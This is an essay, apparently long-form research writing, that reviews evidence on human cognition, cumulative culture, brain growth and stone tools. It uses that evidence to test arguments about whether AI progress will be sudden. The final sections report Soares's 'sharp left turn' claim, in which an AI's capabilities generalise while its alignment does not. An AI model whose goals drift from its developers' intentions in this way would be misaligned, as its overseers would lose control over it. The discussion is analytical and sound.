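Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The physical tests covered space, quantities and causes. For example, subjects had to keep track of a hidden reward. The social tests covered learning from a demonstration, communicating, and understanding what someone else saw or intended. Each subject spent three to five hours on the full set of tests.

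| Share of trials correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Judging from noise where a reward is hidden | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Learning a solution from a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |

The children did no better than the chimpanzees on physical problems overall, but about twice as well on social ones. The gap was widest in learning from a demonstration, the skill that cumulative culture most obviously depends on.

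An obvious criticism is that the children were very young. According to Mongabay's *Toddlers have higher social cognition skills than apes* (2007), the researchers chose that age because children's physical skills are then about level with those of chimpanzees. The tie on physical tasks was therefore largely expected, and the informative result is that the children were already far ahead on social tasks. Adult humans are far ahead on physical tasks too, but the study could not show whether this is because they absorb culture, as Herrmann and colleagues believe, or because human brains keep developing for many more years.

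Other animals' scores raise doubts about how much the tests can measure. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) reports that 18 macaques and baboons performed largely like apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports much the same for ravens. If the tests barely distinguish a chimpanzee from a baboon, they could also miss a difference in physical reasoning between a chimpanzee and a child.

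Some of the detailed results are also consistent with the cognitive niche account. The children beat both kinds of ape on the three causal tasks that required a judgement before acting, such as using a noise to work out where a reward was. Herrmann and colleagues concede that the distinctively human skill may be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. They suspect that this skill first evolved for understanding people and was only later applied to objects.

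### A wheel that got faster

In laboratory experiments, researchers can follow a tool's development from its first version, which archaeologists can rarely do. In an experiment published in 2019, French students tried to make a wheel roll faster down a sloping one-metre track. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could slide to any of 12 positions. Its speed depended on how close the weights were to the axle and on where the wheel's centre of mass was at the start.

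The students worked in chains of five, with five attempts each, and every student after the first saw the previous one's last two wheels and their speeds. Over 14 chains, the average time for the metre fell from about 29 seconds at the end of the first student's turn to about 25 at the end of the fifth's, close to the best possible time of about 23. But understanding did not improve. When the researchers asked the students which wheel would win in each of ten pairs, those at the start of the chains got about 4.6 right on average and those at the end about 4.5.

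In another 14 chains, each student could also pass on a written theory, but these chains improved no faster than those without theories. Of the 56 students who received a theory, only six got one that covered both factors, and 18 got an irrelevant one. Students whose theory covered one factor came to understand that factor better and the other worse, apparently because they stopped trying wheels that would have helped them learn about the other.

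The experiment shows that a tool can improve without its makers understanding it any better, but not that their thinking was useless. The students favoured the kind of lopsided wheel that starts quickly rather than placing the weights at random, and the researchers accept that such intuitions sped up the improvement. Each student also got an exact time after nearly every attempt, while a cook who shortens the manioc recipe may not learn the result for years.

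*The elephant in the room* (Osiurak and Reynaud, 2020) argues that researchers who concentrate on social learning have overlooked technical reasoning, the ability to work out how physical objects will act on one another. People need this ability both to invent tools and to understand tools that others have made. When Osiurak and other colleagues partly repeated the wheel experiment in 2021, participants' understanding improved along with their wheels, so the original result may not be general.

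*The elephant in the room* drew 26 commentaries. One of them, *Where does the elephant come from?* (2020), objects that Osiurak and Reynaud do not explain how technical reasoning evolved and argues that deliberate teaching matters more than they allow.

### Knowing what things are for

Most people know that sharp stones cut and that plant fibres can tie things together, without being able to explain why. Psychologists call this semantic knowledge, and it falls between blind copying and causal understanding. In *Semantic knowledge guides innovation and drives cultural evolution*, Yaman, Tian and Lindström (2025) tested how much it helps people invent things.

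The researchers used a game in which players start with six items and combine up to three at a time. Most combinations produce nothing, but a few produce a new item, such as a stone axe, that can be used in later combinations. Even ten items allow 285 combinations, so random guessing soon becomes impractical.

In a computer model of the game, players could learn which items played similar roles. If red paint worked on a log, and blue paint had behaved like red paint before, a player would try blue paint on a log. Some populations could also copy recipes from their most successful member. Populations that did both discovered about twice as many items as those that only copied. Copying gave players more recipes to learn from, which improved their guesses, and better guesses produced more recipes to copy.

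Yaman and colleagues then had 1,243 people play, either alone or in groups of six who could see one another's discoveries. Some saw pictures of real objects, and others saw abstract symbols that combined by the same recipes. Groups with pictures discovered more items, and their advantage was larger in groups that copied more. Groups with symbols discovered about as many items as computer programs that combined items at random.

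So people who could copy but did not know what anything was for did no better than chance. That is a serious problem for any version of the cultural account that treats invention as random variation. But the game favors semantic knowledge, because its designers chose recipes that make sense to people. Outside a game, what people think they know can mislead them, as the theories about the wheel did. Semantic knowledge is also largely cultural, since people learn most of it from others, so the result does not show that individual cleverness explains the inventions.

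The wheel and the game seem to support opposite conclusions mainly because they are different kinds of problem. A slightly better wheel rolls slightly faster, so the maker learns something from nearly any small change, and copying the better wheels is enough. In the game, a combination that is almost right produces nothing. Hinton and Nowlan's simulated organisms faced the same difficulty, and their search also needed help. Shaping a bow is mostly like improving the wheel, while thinking of putting a rudder on a kayak is more like the game.

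### Foresight and culture together

The evidence best fits an account that combines foresight and culture. People can imagine changes and reject many of the bad ones before losing time or risking injury on them. They try the rest to find out which work, and culture preserves those and passes them on. Whiten and Erdal reach a similar conclusion from studying early hunting in *The human socio-cognitive niche and its evolutionary origins*. They call the cognitive niche "compelling, yet insufficient" and add cooperation, equality within groups, language, culture and the ability to infer what other people are thinking.

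A made-up example shows why both foresight and culture matter. Suppose a good kayak needs 30 improvements, and a maker can test 100 changes in her lifetime. If one change in 100 helps and she chooses blindly, she will make about one improvement. If she can foresee most of the failures, she might make five. In either case, she can reach 30 only by building on improvements learned from other makers.

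| | Without foresight | With foresight |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody copies | Never more than about 1 improvement | Never more than about 5 |
| Each maker copies the last | 30 improvements in 30 generations, about 840 years | 30 improvements in 6 generations, about 170 years |

In this example, foresight makes progress five times faster, but only culture lets it continue past one lifetime. The figures assume perfect copying, one maker at a time, and improvements that never get harder to find, so real progress could be faster or slower. Imagining actions does speed people up, as Vinge said, but most of the difference between a kayak and anything a chimpanzee makes comes from the bottom row of the table.

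Foresight and culture probably also shaped each other, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributed. Richerson and Boyd (2020), in *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages*, begin their cultural account with an ape ancestor that was already highly intelligent. Living among others worth copying may then have favoured more intelligent individuals. Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, found that Sumatran orangutans in zoos solved problems better than Bornean orangutans, which are more solitary in the wild. But Whiten (2017), in *When does cultural transmission favour or instead substitute for general intelligence?*, points out that an animal that can copy has less need to work things out for itself, so culture might sometimes have the opposite effect.

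People now depend on both foresight and culture, whatever the history of the two. When the Polar Inuit lost their kayak makers, they went without kayaks for forty years, even though they still had their foresight and remembered what a kayak was.

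## Whether the rise of humans was sudden

Foresight and culture help explain why humans adapt quickly, but not how abruptly they began to do so. Vinge expected machines to cause a sudden change partly because he thought the rise of humans had been sudden. Whether it was sudden depends on what one measures and on whether the timescale is lifetimes or millions of years.

### Measuring a jump

AI Impacts is a research group that studies the history of technology for clues about the future of AI. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* measures a jump by how many years of earlier progress it equals. Suppose the best machine of some kind scored 600 five years ago, and the record had been rising by two points a year. If a new machine scores 800, the gain of 200 points equals 100 years of progress at the old rate. Only five years have passed, so the machine is 95 years early.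 A discontinuity is a jump like this one, far above the earlier trend. AI Impacts calls a jump of at least ten years substantial and one of at least a hundred years large.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) applied this method to 38 trends in technology. Twenty contained a substantial jump, and twelve contained a large one that clearly broke with a well-established trend. But the group picked these trends because they seemed likely to contain jumps, so jumps are probably less common in other trends.

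Whether a change looks sudden can depend entirely on the measure. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per kilogram of explosive, but they were not clearly an advance in energy per dollar. It can also depend on the curve one expects. If one expects steady growth, the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships made eleven jumps between 1637 and 1876, but it never jumped more than ten years ahead of a hyperbola, a curve whose growth rate keeps rising.

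A trend can also speed up a lot without jumping far. In 1956 a British jet, the Fairey Delta 2, set an airspeed record only 19 years ahead of the trend, but from then on the record rose about eight times as fast as before.

Some comparisons between humans and other animals produce infinite jumps that mean very little. For example, the number of species that had visited the Moon went from zero to one in 1969, when humans landed there. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* sets aside jumps from zero because every new thing produces one, such as the first scooter of a new brand. A useful measure must be one on which earlier apes had already made some progress.

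### A timeline

The last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees lived five to seven million years ago. Most of the later dates in this table come from *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* (Key, 2026). Hominins are humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees.

| Years ago | Earliest good evidence |
|---|---|
| 3.3 million | Stone tools, at Lomekwi in Kenya |
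| 2.9 million | Oldowan tools, mainly sharp flakes struck from a stone |
| 1.75 million | Acheulean tools, such as hand axes with two worked faces |
| 1.5 million | Regular manufacture of bone tools |
| 780,000 | Use of fire, which may have begun much earlier |
| 400,000 | Wooden spears and digging sticks |
| About 300,000 | *Homo sapiens*, and flakes whose shape the maker planned by preparing the stone |
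| 77,000 | The finely worked Still Bay points of southern Africa |
| About 12,000 | Farming |
| About 250 | Industry based on machines |

The older dates are minimums, since archaeologists are very unlikely to have found the earliest example of any kind of tool. Based on how the known sites are spaced in time, Key estimates that hominins began flaking stone about 3.9 million years ago, 600,000 years before the oldest tools in the table.

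### Brain size

Brain size provides one of the longest records of the rise of humans. According to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*, *Australopithecus*, an early hominin genus, had a brain of about 450 cubic centimetres, similar to a great ape's today. *Homo sapiens* and Neanderthals reached about 1,350–1,500. A gain of 900 cubic centimetres over three million years averages less than a hundredth of a cubic centimetre per generation.

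Researchers disagree about how steady this growth was. *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* (Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) analysed 285 fossil skulls, using 1,000 possible family trees to allow for uncertainty about how the species were related. It found that brains grew relative to body size within each species, and grew faster in later species. *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* (Miller, Barton and Nunn, 2019) also found that brain growth accelerated. These results count against the view that brains stayed the same size for long periods and then grew in brief bursts.

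Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, found pauses in the growth of human brains. He grouped the skulls into intervals of 100,000 years and found that brains grew between 2 million and 1.5 million years ago and again from about 700,000 years ago, but changed little before and between those periods. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* also reports too many periods without growth to fit a smooth curve.

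The studies may disagree partly because they measured different things. Gingerich followed brain volume along one broad line of descent, while Püschel and colleagues separated the species and adjusted for body size. But 184 of their skulls had no matching estimate of body size, so they drew one from the range for the species. Their results hardly changed when they tried other ways of filling in the missing sizes and classifying the skulls.

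Even the bursts that Gingerich found lasted at least 500,000 years, or about 18,000 generations. He estimated that brain size typically changed by 0.15 standard deviations from one generation to the next, about as much as other traits do in living populations. If every change had been upward, brains would have grown by a standard deviation in under 200 years. Almost all the changes must therefore have cancelled out, and a very slight tendency towards larger brains was enough to triple their size.

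The number of neurons, or nerve cells, follows a similar pattern. In *The Human Brain in Numbers* (2009), the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel described the human brain as a linearly scaled-up primate brain, meaning it has about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its size. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* reports that humans have about three times as many neurons as gorillas and orangutans. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* reports that the share of neurons in the cerebral cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, is also normal for a primate. Yudkowsky infers a good deal about machines from how modest these differences are.

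The counts are rough. The usual figure for humans is 86 billion neurons, but Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, argues that the true number could be from 61 to 99 billion. The total can also mislead. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, counted 257 billion neurons in the brain of an African elephant, about three times the human figure. But 251 billion of them were in the cerebellum, which helps control movement, and only about 6 billion were in the rest of the brain. A count of neurons also cannot show whether evolution rewired them in some important way.

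Brain size does not track technology closely either. *Homo floresiensis*, a metre-tall species that lived on an Indonesian island until about 50,000 years ago, had a brain of around 430 cubic centimetres but made sophisticated tools. The brains of *Homo sapiens* were largest in the late Stone Age and have since shrunk a little, so people developed farming, writing and industry without further brain growth.

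### Stone tools

A tool's complexity is more relevant to the comparison. Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, counted the distinct steps in making various stone tools. Their sample contained 62 ways of making tools from 57 sites, according to ScienceAlert's *a critical boom in technology*.

To estimate how complex a tool could get without cumulative culture, the researchers looked at tools used by chimpanzees and other primates, stones flaked by people with no training, and stones flaked at random. These took between one and six steps to make. Ancient tools from before 1.8 million years ago took two to four, so one individual could plausibly have invented any of them. Arizona State University's *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) gives a range of four to seven steps for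 tools made between 1.8 million and about 600,000 years ago, and five to 18 for those made since.

By AI Impacts' arithmetic, this was an enormous jump. The maximum rose from four steps to seven in 1.2 million years, or one step every 400,000 years. At that rate, the next 11 steps would have taken 4.4 million years, but they took only 600,000, so they came 3.8 million years early. Even if one expects constant percentage growth instead, they came about 1.4 million years early.

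But over 600,000 years, those 11 steps average one every 55,000 years, or about 2,000 generations. Nobody alive at the time could have noticed that toolmaking was speeding up. Three periods are also too few to show whether complexity jumped at some point or just began to grow faster.

Complexity can be measured in ways other than counting steps. *Measuring hierarchical structure across hominid percussive tool-use sequences* compared how chimpanzees use tools with how people make Oldowan and Acheulean tools, based on how routines contain smaller routines. Acheulean toolmaking had the deepest nesting, but Oldowan toolmaking used the most separate rules. Chimpanzee tool use scored lowest on both measures, though its range for depth of nesting overlapped with that of Oldowan toolmaking.

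Stone also survives far better than other materials. People may have been making complicated nets, bags or shelters long before 600,000 years ago, but almost none of these would have lasted. Cumulative culture therefore probably began no later than Paige and Perreault's date, and it could have begun much earlier.

### The disputed "human revolution"

Many archaeologists once believed that modern behaviour appeared suddenly about 50,000–40,000 years ago. Art, ornaments and finely made bone tools became common in Europe around then, and some writers suggested that a mutation had changed the human brain. Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks argued in *The Revolution That Wasn't* (2000) that most of these things had appeared in Africa tens of thousands of years earlier, at widely scattered places and times. The change in Europe seems sudden largely because people arrived there with habits that had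 developed elsewhere.

In *The Revolution That Still Isn't* (2023), Eleanor Scerri and Manuel Will found no moment when the full set of modern behaviors appeared together, but they also rejected the idea that these behaviors built up steadily across Africa. New practices appeared in some regions but not others, and some later disappeared. Scerri and Will think this has more to do with population size and how much contact people had than with any change in the brain.

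The production of symbolic objects may still have sped up after 45,000 years ago. *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* (Colagè and d'Errico, 2025) cites a study which found that the rapid rise in these objects is too large to be explained by preservation alone. It also cites a survey of present-day African foragers, who behave in ways as modern as anyone else but may leave few lasting traces of it. People could therefore have started making more durable ornaments without becoming any more capable of making them.

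Colagè and d'Errico looked at 103 Stone Age practices and asked how people must have taught each one. They conclude that people could explain things openly, perhaps with gestures and some speech, at least 600,000 years ago, and that the period between 200,000 and 100,000 years ago was crucial for modern language. These dates depend on modern archaeologists' judgement of how hard each practice was to learn, which Colagè and d'Errico acknowledge could be wrong.

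### Population and output

Technology lets more people survive, so the size of the population is another rough measure of it. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer proposed that more people have more ideas, and that better technology then feeds more people. His model predicts that the growth rate rises in proportion to the population:

growth rate = kN

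N is the number of people and k is a constant. Each time the population doubles, its growth rate doubles too, so the next doubling takes half as long. This gives a hyperbola, which looks flat for a long time and then rises steeply, although the rule never changes.

Kremer used estimates of about 125,000 people a million years ago, 4 million in 10,000 BC and 170 million in AD 1. The population doubled about every 200,000 years until 10,000 BC, and about every 1,850 years from then until AD 1. Kremer also compared lands that rising seas had cut off at the end of the last ice age. By 1500 the Old World, which had the most people to begin with, had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and finally Tasmania.

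Robin Hanson, Vinge's critic in the 1998 debate, interpreted similar evidence differently. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), he modeled two million years of estimated world output as three periods of steady growth, which he called modes. Output doubled about every 224,000 years under hunting, every 909 years under farming and every 6.3 years under industry. The world economy has recently taken about 20 years to double, longer than the 6.3 years in his model.

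Output grew by about 0.01% per generation under hunting and about 2% under farming. Growth was therefore much faster under farming, but a farmer would hardly have seen any progress in his lifetime.

The disagreement between Kremer and Hanson, like the one over warships, depends on which trend one expects. History has two discontinuities compared with steady growth, but needs none if growth is expected to be hyperbolic. This is hard to settle from population figures, because nobody counted the world's population 10,000 or a million years ago. Kremer's rule has also stopped working, as he expected. Population growth has slowed since the 1960s because people in richer countries have fewer children.

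Neither account shows a break when *Homo sapiens* first appeared. Hanson's hunting mode continues through that period, and the two great accelerations came when human brains were hardly changing. The human spread over the planet, which Perreault's 2026 study estimated at 300 times the usual pace for mammals, also happened mostly in the last 60,000 years.

### How a smooth cause can have an abrupt effect

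A slow and steady improvement in how well people learn from one another could have produced a sharp change in what they were able to do. A simple model shows how. Suppose a group knows N techniques. The next generation learns a fraction f of them and forgets the rest. Each technique also inspires b new ones on average, as cord might suggest a net, and people discover v more without building on anything. The next generation then has:

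N′ = (f + b)N + v

If f + b is less than 1, the group loses more of its old techniques than it replaces by building on them. The number of techniques settles where the losses equal the gains:

N = v / (1 − f − b)

If b is 0.03 and v is 1, people with 100 techniques derive three new ones from them in a generation and find one more independently.

| Fraction of techniques kept (f) | Where the number of techniques settles |
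|---|---|
| 0.90 | 14 |
| 0.93 | 25 |
| 0.95 | 50 |
| 0.96 | 100 |
| 0.965 | 200 |
| 0.97 | Never: it grows by one each generation |
| 0.98 | Never: it grows by more than 1% each generation |

Raising f from 0.90 to 0.95 adds only 36 techniques. Raising it to 0.965 adds another 150, and raising it to 0.97 removes the limit altogether. The learners still change only gradually at 0.97, with each generation forgetting slightly less than its parents did.

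Suppose a group has settled at 50 techniques with an f of 0.95, and f rises to 0.98. The next generation has 51.5 techniques, so a person might see one or two new ones in her lifetime. The group reaches 100 after 29 generations, or about 800 years. Later doublings take longer, because independent discoveries matter less as the total grows, but none takes more than about 70 generations, or just under 2,000 years. After 14,000 years the group has more than 21,000 techniques. This growth is extremely fast by the standards of human evolution, but no one experiences a sudden jump in their lifetime.

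The model greatly overestimates long-run growth. It assumes that people can pass on 98% of 21,000 techniques as easily as 98% of 50, which would be impossible without specialists, writing or a much larger population. It also assumes that good ideas never get harder to find. A real group might cross the threshold, add techniques for a while and then stall at a higher level. It could also fall back, as the Polar Inuit did when an epidemic killed the people who knew how to make kayaks.

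Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland reached a similar conclusion with a more detailed model in *Transmission Fidelity Is the Key to the Build-up of Cumulative Culture* (2012). In their simulations, groups could lose techniques, invent new ones, modify old ones or combine two into a third. A small increase in how faithfully people passed techniques on was enough to start cumulative culture. Inventing techniques from scratch made almost no difference, and combining them mattered more than modifying them.

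The simple model gives the same result for inventing from scratch. Doubling v only raises the limit from 50 techniques to 100, whereas forgetting 2% of techniques instead of 5% removes the limit. But faithful copying has no special importance in the model, because raising b from 0.03 to 0.06 has the same effect as raising f from 0.95 to 0.98. A group could cross the threshold by building on its techniques more often, without remembering them any better.

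Early stone tools look like the work of groups below the threshold. Key, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, found no gap in the African Oldowan record long enough to suggest that hominins ever lost the ability to make such tools. Hominins made these tools for more than a million years, but the tools hardly became more complex. They may not have copied one another's methods. *Costs of Early Stone Toolmaking cannot Establish the Presence of Know-how Copying* argues that each generation may have been able to work out the methods again for itself, in which case the tools would have depended on v and hardly on f.

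### Brains and culture driving each other

The threshold model doesn't explain why f would rise. Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues offer an explanation in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*. They propose that brains grew because larger ones can store and manage more useful knowledge, whether an animal works it out alone or learns it from others. They assume in their model that a larger brain needs more food, takes longer to develop and makes birth harder, but can hold more knowledge, which helps an animal survive and have offspring.

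In most species, the drawbacks of larger brains soon stop brains from growing further. But if animals copy accurately and have knowledgeable neighbours, knowledge can build up over the generations. There is then more worth learning, so selection favours brains that learn better, which lets still more knowledge build up. Muthukrishna and colleagues call this second idea the cumulative cultural brain hypothesis, and think that only a narrow set of conditions starts the loop. One difficulty is that animals gain little from copying until one of them knows something worth copying.

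The loop also explains how knowledge could keep growing after brains stopped growing. Once brains had become about as large as birth allows, people could still divide knowledge among specialists, spend longer in education and teach more accurately. The loop can also run backwards. If a species began to copy less accurately or lost access to knowledge, the disadvantages of its large brains would outweigh the benefits, and selection would shrink them.

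Püschel and colleagues say that the accelerating brain growth they found is consistent with a loop of this kind, but other explanations fit it too. *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) presents a model that reproduces the brain and body sizes of seven hominin species without direct selection for larger brains. In the model, selection acts on fertility, and brains grow because the genes that affect egg development late in life also affect brain size. This happens only when life is hard and, apparently, when there is cumulative culture. So culture could have been essential to brain growth even if selection did not favor better memory.

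Fossils rarely show which change came first. Key gives the example of a small bony projection that steadies the hand under heavy loads. The oldest known hominin example is 1.42 million years old, while Acheulean tools go back 1.75 million years. The projection may have made heavy tools practical, or generations of using heavy tools may have favoured people who had it. Researchers also have almost no DNA from this period, so they can't trace the relevant genes as they can with milk digestion.

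The dates are too coarse to show whether a change took centuries or tens of thousands of years. Gingerich's periods of 100,000 years each contain about 3,600 generations. At that scale, a mutation that transformed language within a few centuries and a slight improvement in teaching that took 2,000 generations to spread would both look like a single step. An abrupt change in the tools is therefore weak evidence of an abrupt change in the people who made them. A gradual change in the tools doesn't rule out an abrupt change in the people, because people with a new ability would still have needed many generations to build up techniques.

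## The inference from humans to machines, premise by premise

Even a complete history of early humans would not be enough to predict what machines will do. That takes a further argument, and writers on AI have drawn two from the human case, one about speed and one about thresholds.

Vinge argued from speed. He did not number his premises, but they come to roughly this:

1. Natural selection adapts animals slowly, because it can test variants only on living bodies.
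2. Humans can test options much faster by simulating them.
3. That faster testing gave humans their power to change the world more quickly than other animals could adapt.
4. Machines will test options much faster than humans do.
5. A faster way of testing options will have the same kind of effect again.

Therefore machines will open a regime as new as the human one was.

The argument from thresholds starts with chimpanzees:

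1. Human brains differ only a little in design from chimpanzee brains.
2. Humans have vastly more power over the world than chimpanzees do.
3. The small difference in design caused the vast difference in power.
4. Small changes to AI systems can have the same kind of effect.

Therefore some small improvement may suddenly make an AI system vastly more powerful.

If Vinge's premises are true, machines will change the world much faster than people do, but they could reach that pace gradually, as computers improve. The threshold argument, by contrast, supports a sudden change, and it could hold even for machines that think no faster than people.

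Biology and archaeology bear mainly on the first three of Vinge's premises. Selection is slow in large mammals and people can simulate outcomes, as he says, but it is much less clear that fast testing gave humans their power. Even trial and error without simulation is thousands of times faster than selection, and culture accounts for most of the difference between a kayak and a chimpanzee's stick. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) points out that the dominant species did not become dominant by evolving the fastest neurons. Adding culture to the third premise can repair Vinge's argument, but then the premise about machines must also require them to keep and build on one another's results, as well as test options quickly.

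The best-known form of the threshold argument is what Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls the "sharp left turn". Steven Byrnes (2025) quotes him at length in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*. Soares expects some team to eventually build an AI whose abilities extend far enough beyond its training for it to master physics, bioengineering and psychology. It would not need special training for its greatest feats, just as people reached the Moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering. Soares adds that the AI's alignment, or how well its goals match its developers' intentions, will not extend in the same way.

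### Yudkowsky's reading of human evolution

Yudkowsky's paper is an unusually detailed attempt to use human evolution as evidence about AI. He wanted to know whether intelligence gets harder to improve as it rises. By his dates, *Homo erectus* appeared about 3.2 million years after *Australopithecus*, and modern humans appeared 1.8 million years after that. If each step had been much harder than the last, the second stretch should have taken far longer than the first, but he sees no sign of such a slowdown.

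He himself raises the objection that species names are arbitrary markers, so the later stretch may have been shorter because less happened in it. He replies that brain size, tools and campfires all seem to have advanced at a steady or slightly rising pace. The studies of brain size broadly support him, although Gingerich found long pauses.

Selection for intelligence may also have become much stronger. Early humans increasingly used their brains to compete, so stronger selection could have hidden a growing difficulty in improving the brain. Yudkowsky answers with population genetics. A new mutation that raises its carriers' fitness by a fraction s has only about a 2s chance of ever becoming universal, and if it does, it takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations in a population of N. With an advantage of 3% in a population of 500,000, that is a 6% chance and 875 generations. If the advantage were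 a thousandth as large, the chance would be 0.006%, and the spread would take some 24 million years. So each mutation that improved human brains, including the latest ones, must have given its carriers a substantial advantage.

This is a good argument about fitness, but a large gain in fitness need not reflect a large gain in problem-solving ability. If everyone wants the cleverest mate available, for example, being very slightly cleverer could bring many more children. Yudkowsky accepts that such competition would weaken his inference.

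He also argues from the brain's energy use. A human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same work on 19%. If more thinking had little further use, later generations would keep the energy saving and have smaller brains. But human brains grew as they improved, so for most of the period extra thinking must have been worth the energy it used. He allows that the returns may have levelled off recently, which would fit the slight shrinkage of human brains since the late Stone Age.

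All this amounts to a history of steady improvement, and by itself it would suggest that AI will improve steadily as well. Yudkowsky gets a sudden rise by adding Good's feedback loop, in which the system that improves is also the one doing the improving. In a simple version:

rate of improvement = I/D

I is the system's ability and D is the effort needed to raise it by one unit. If D stays constant, ability doubles at equal intervals. If D rises in proportion to I, ability grows by the same amount each year, and if D rises faster, growth slows. Human evolution is evidence that D did not rise steeply, at least for natural selection and up to the human level, but it is not evidence about how long a doubling would take. Yudkowsky says that an AI might take years, months, days or seconds to reach superintelligence.

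His own illustration shows why the threshold does not determine the time. In a nuclear reactor, each neutron leads on average to k new ones. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and sustains itself if k is above 1. Enrico Fermi calculated that the first reactor, built from layers of uranium and graphite bricks in Chicago in 1942, would cross this line between its 56th and 57th layers, so one more layer was enough to make the reaction sustain itself. But when Fermi let it run at a k of 1.0006, the reaction took two minutes to double, because a few of the neutrons emerge only after a delay. If all the neutrons had emerged immediately, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same k.

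Another question is whether a record of natural selection applies to engineers at all. Yudkowsky thinks engineers should have an easier time than selection did. An engineer can hold a whole design in her head, whereas selection requires every intermediate form to be useful, which is why animals have legs and hardly any living thing has a freely turning wheel. If blind selection got from *Homo erectus* to modern humans fairly quickly, engineers who had already built something like *Homo erectus* should not get stuck there. He would be astonished if they took 80 years to reach that stage and another 90 to reach the equivalent of modern humans.

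The weak point is the assumption that engineers will pass through a stage anything like *Homo erectus*. They may build systems that surpass people at some tasks and fall behind animals at others, as chess programs did. In that case, we could infer little from the order in which human abilities evolved about which will be hard to build. Yudkowsky recognizes this too, and says that if the figures of 80 and 90 years proved right, he would conclude that the engineers had matched *Homo erectus* by some method that did not extend to what modern humans can do.

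### What evolution was selecting for

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, accepts that humans became vastly more powerful than chimpanzees in a short time by evolutionary standards, but he denies that small changes to AI will have the same kind of effect. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated this in writing, starting from an essay by Christiano.

Christiano's explanation is that evolution selected for leaving offspring, not for the ability to build power stations, and that change was gradual when measured by offspring. Other measures can jump when nobody is selecting for them. Suppose a breeder picks the fastest racing dogs in each litter. The dogs get slightly faster every generation, until one year they can clear the kennel fence, and escapes go from none to dozens. If the breeder had been selecting for jumping, the height the dogs could clear would have risen a few centimetres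 at a time. Christiano says AI developers will be selecting for usefulness all along, so usefulness should rise smoothly.

His smooth rise would still be fast. He defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles within four years before it first doubles within one year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, compared with the 3% he takes as normal today. AI Impacts also considered the argument from human ancestors weak, because evolution does not seem to have been selecting for what humans are now so good at, and because the human advantage may lie more in sharing discoveries than in individual ability.

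Richard Ngo, the AI researcher who named this the changing selection pressures argument, asked why chimpanzees never developed a culture like the human one. One possible reason is that evolution didn't select for it, even though it would have been useful. For example, language is no use to a speaker without a listener, and shared knowledge helps the group more than the individual who shares it. This explanation would support Christiano. But culture might also be nearly useless until animals can copy each other accurately, and then abruptly become useful. A developer selecting for usefulness would see the same abrupt rise. Or culture might depend on complicated skills that have to evolve first. Ngo gave these three explanations probabilities of 45%, 40% and 15%, respectively, which he called very rough.

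The archaeology does not settle which is right, but the threshold model of culture favours the abrupt one. In that model, small improvements in copying accuracy make hardly any difference for a long time, then an enormous one. Whether progress looks smooth therefore depends on whether developers measure the right thing. A developer who tested each version for how much culture it had accumulated would see little reason to continue until just before the threshold, while testing for copying accuracy would show steady progress.

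Ngo doubted that they always will. AI researchers neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's book *Perceptrons* emphasized their limits. Computers keep getting cheaper while researchers overlook an idea, so the idea may have a larger effect when someone tries it. Developers also tend to train for what they can easily measure and hope that other abilities follow, much as evolution selected humans for having offspring and some became mathematicians. Ngo concluded that Christiano's argument was plausible but far from fully convincing.

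Yudkowsky objected more strongly, arguing that Christiano had shown only that AI development differs from evolution and had then assumed that anything different will be smooth. In Yudkowsky's view, the human case also shows that the space of possible designs contains at least one small change with enormously wide effects, so developers could come across another. He reasoned that selection can add only a few genes at a time, and that it favoured the ones that made us human because they helped with tasks such as chipping hand axes and outwitting neighbours, yet the same brains turned out to be capable of nuclear engineering. He says chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's "tech" but less than 10% of the human effect on the world.

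He is right that such a change exists, since humans are an example. But people with essentially modern brains took thousands of generations to develop nuclear engineering, and for most of that time an observer would have seen a moderately successful ape. That delay supports Christiano if AI systems would also have to build up their knowledge slowly, and Yudkowsky if they would not.

The two also disagree about what precursors are like. Christiano expects an incredibly powerful AI to come after one that is merely very powerful. Yudkowsky replies that the Wright brothers built prototypes, but not ones that flew 80% more slowly. Both patterns have occurred. AI Impacts deliberately looked for technologies likely to have made large jumps, and found such jumps in some of those it studied. A jump in AI would therefore have precedents, but one should not expect a jump in a technology chosen at random.

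### What died with each generation

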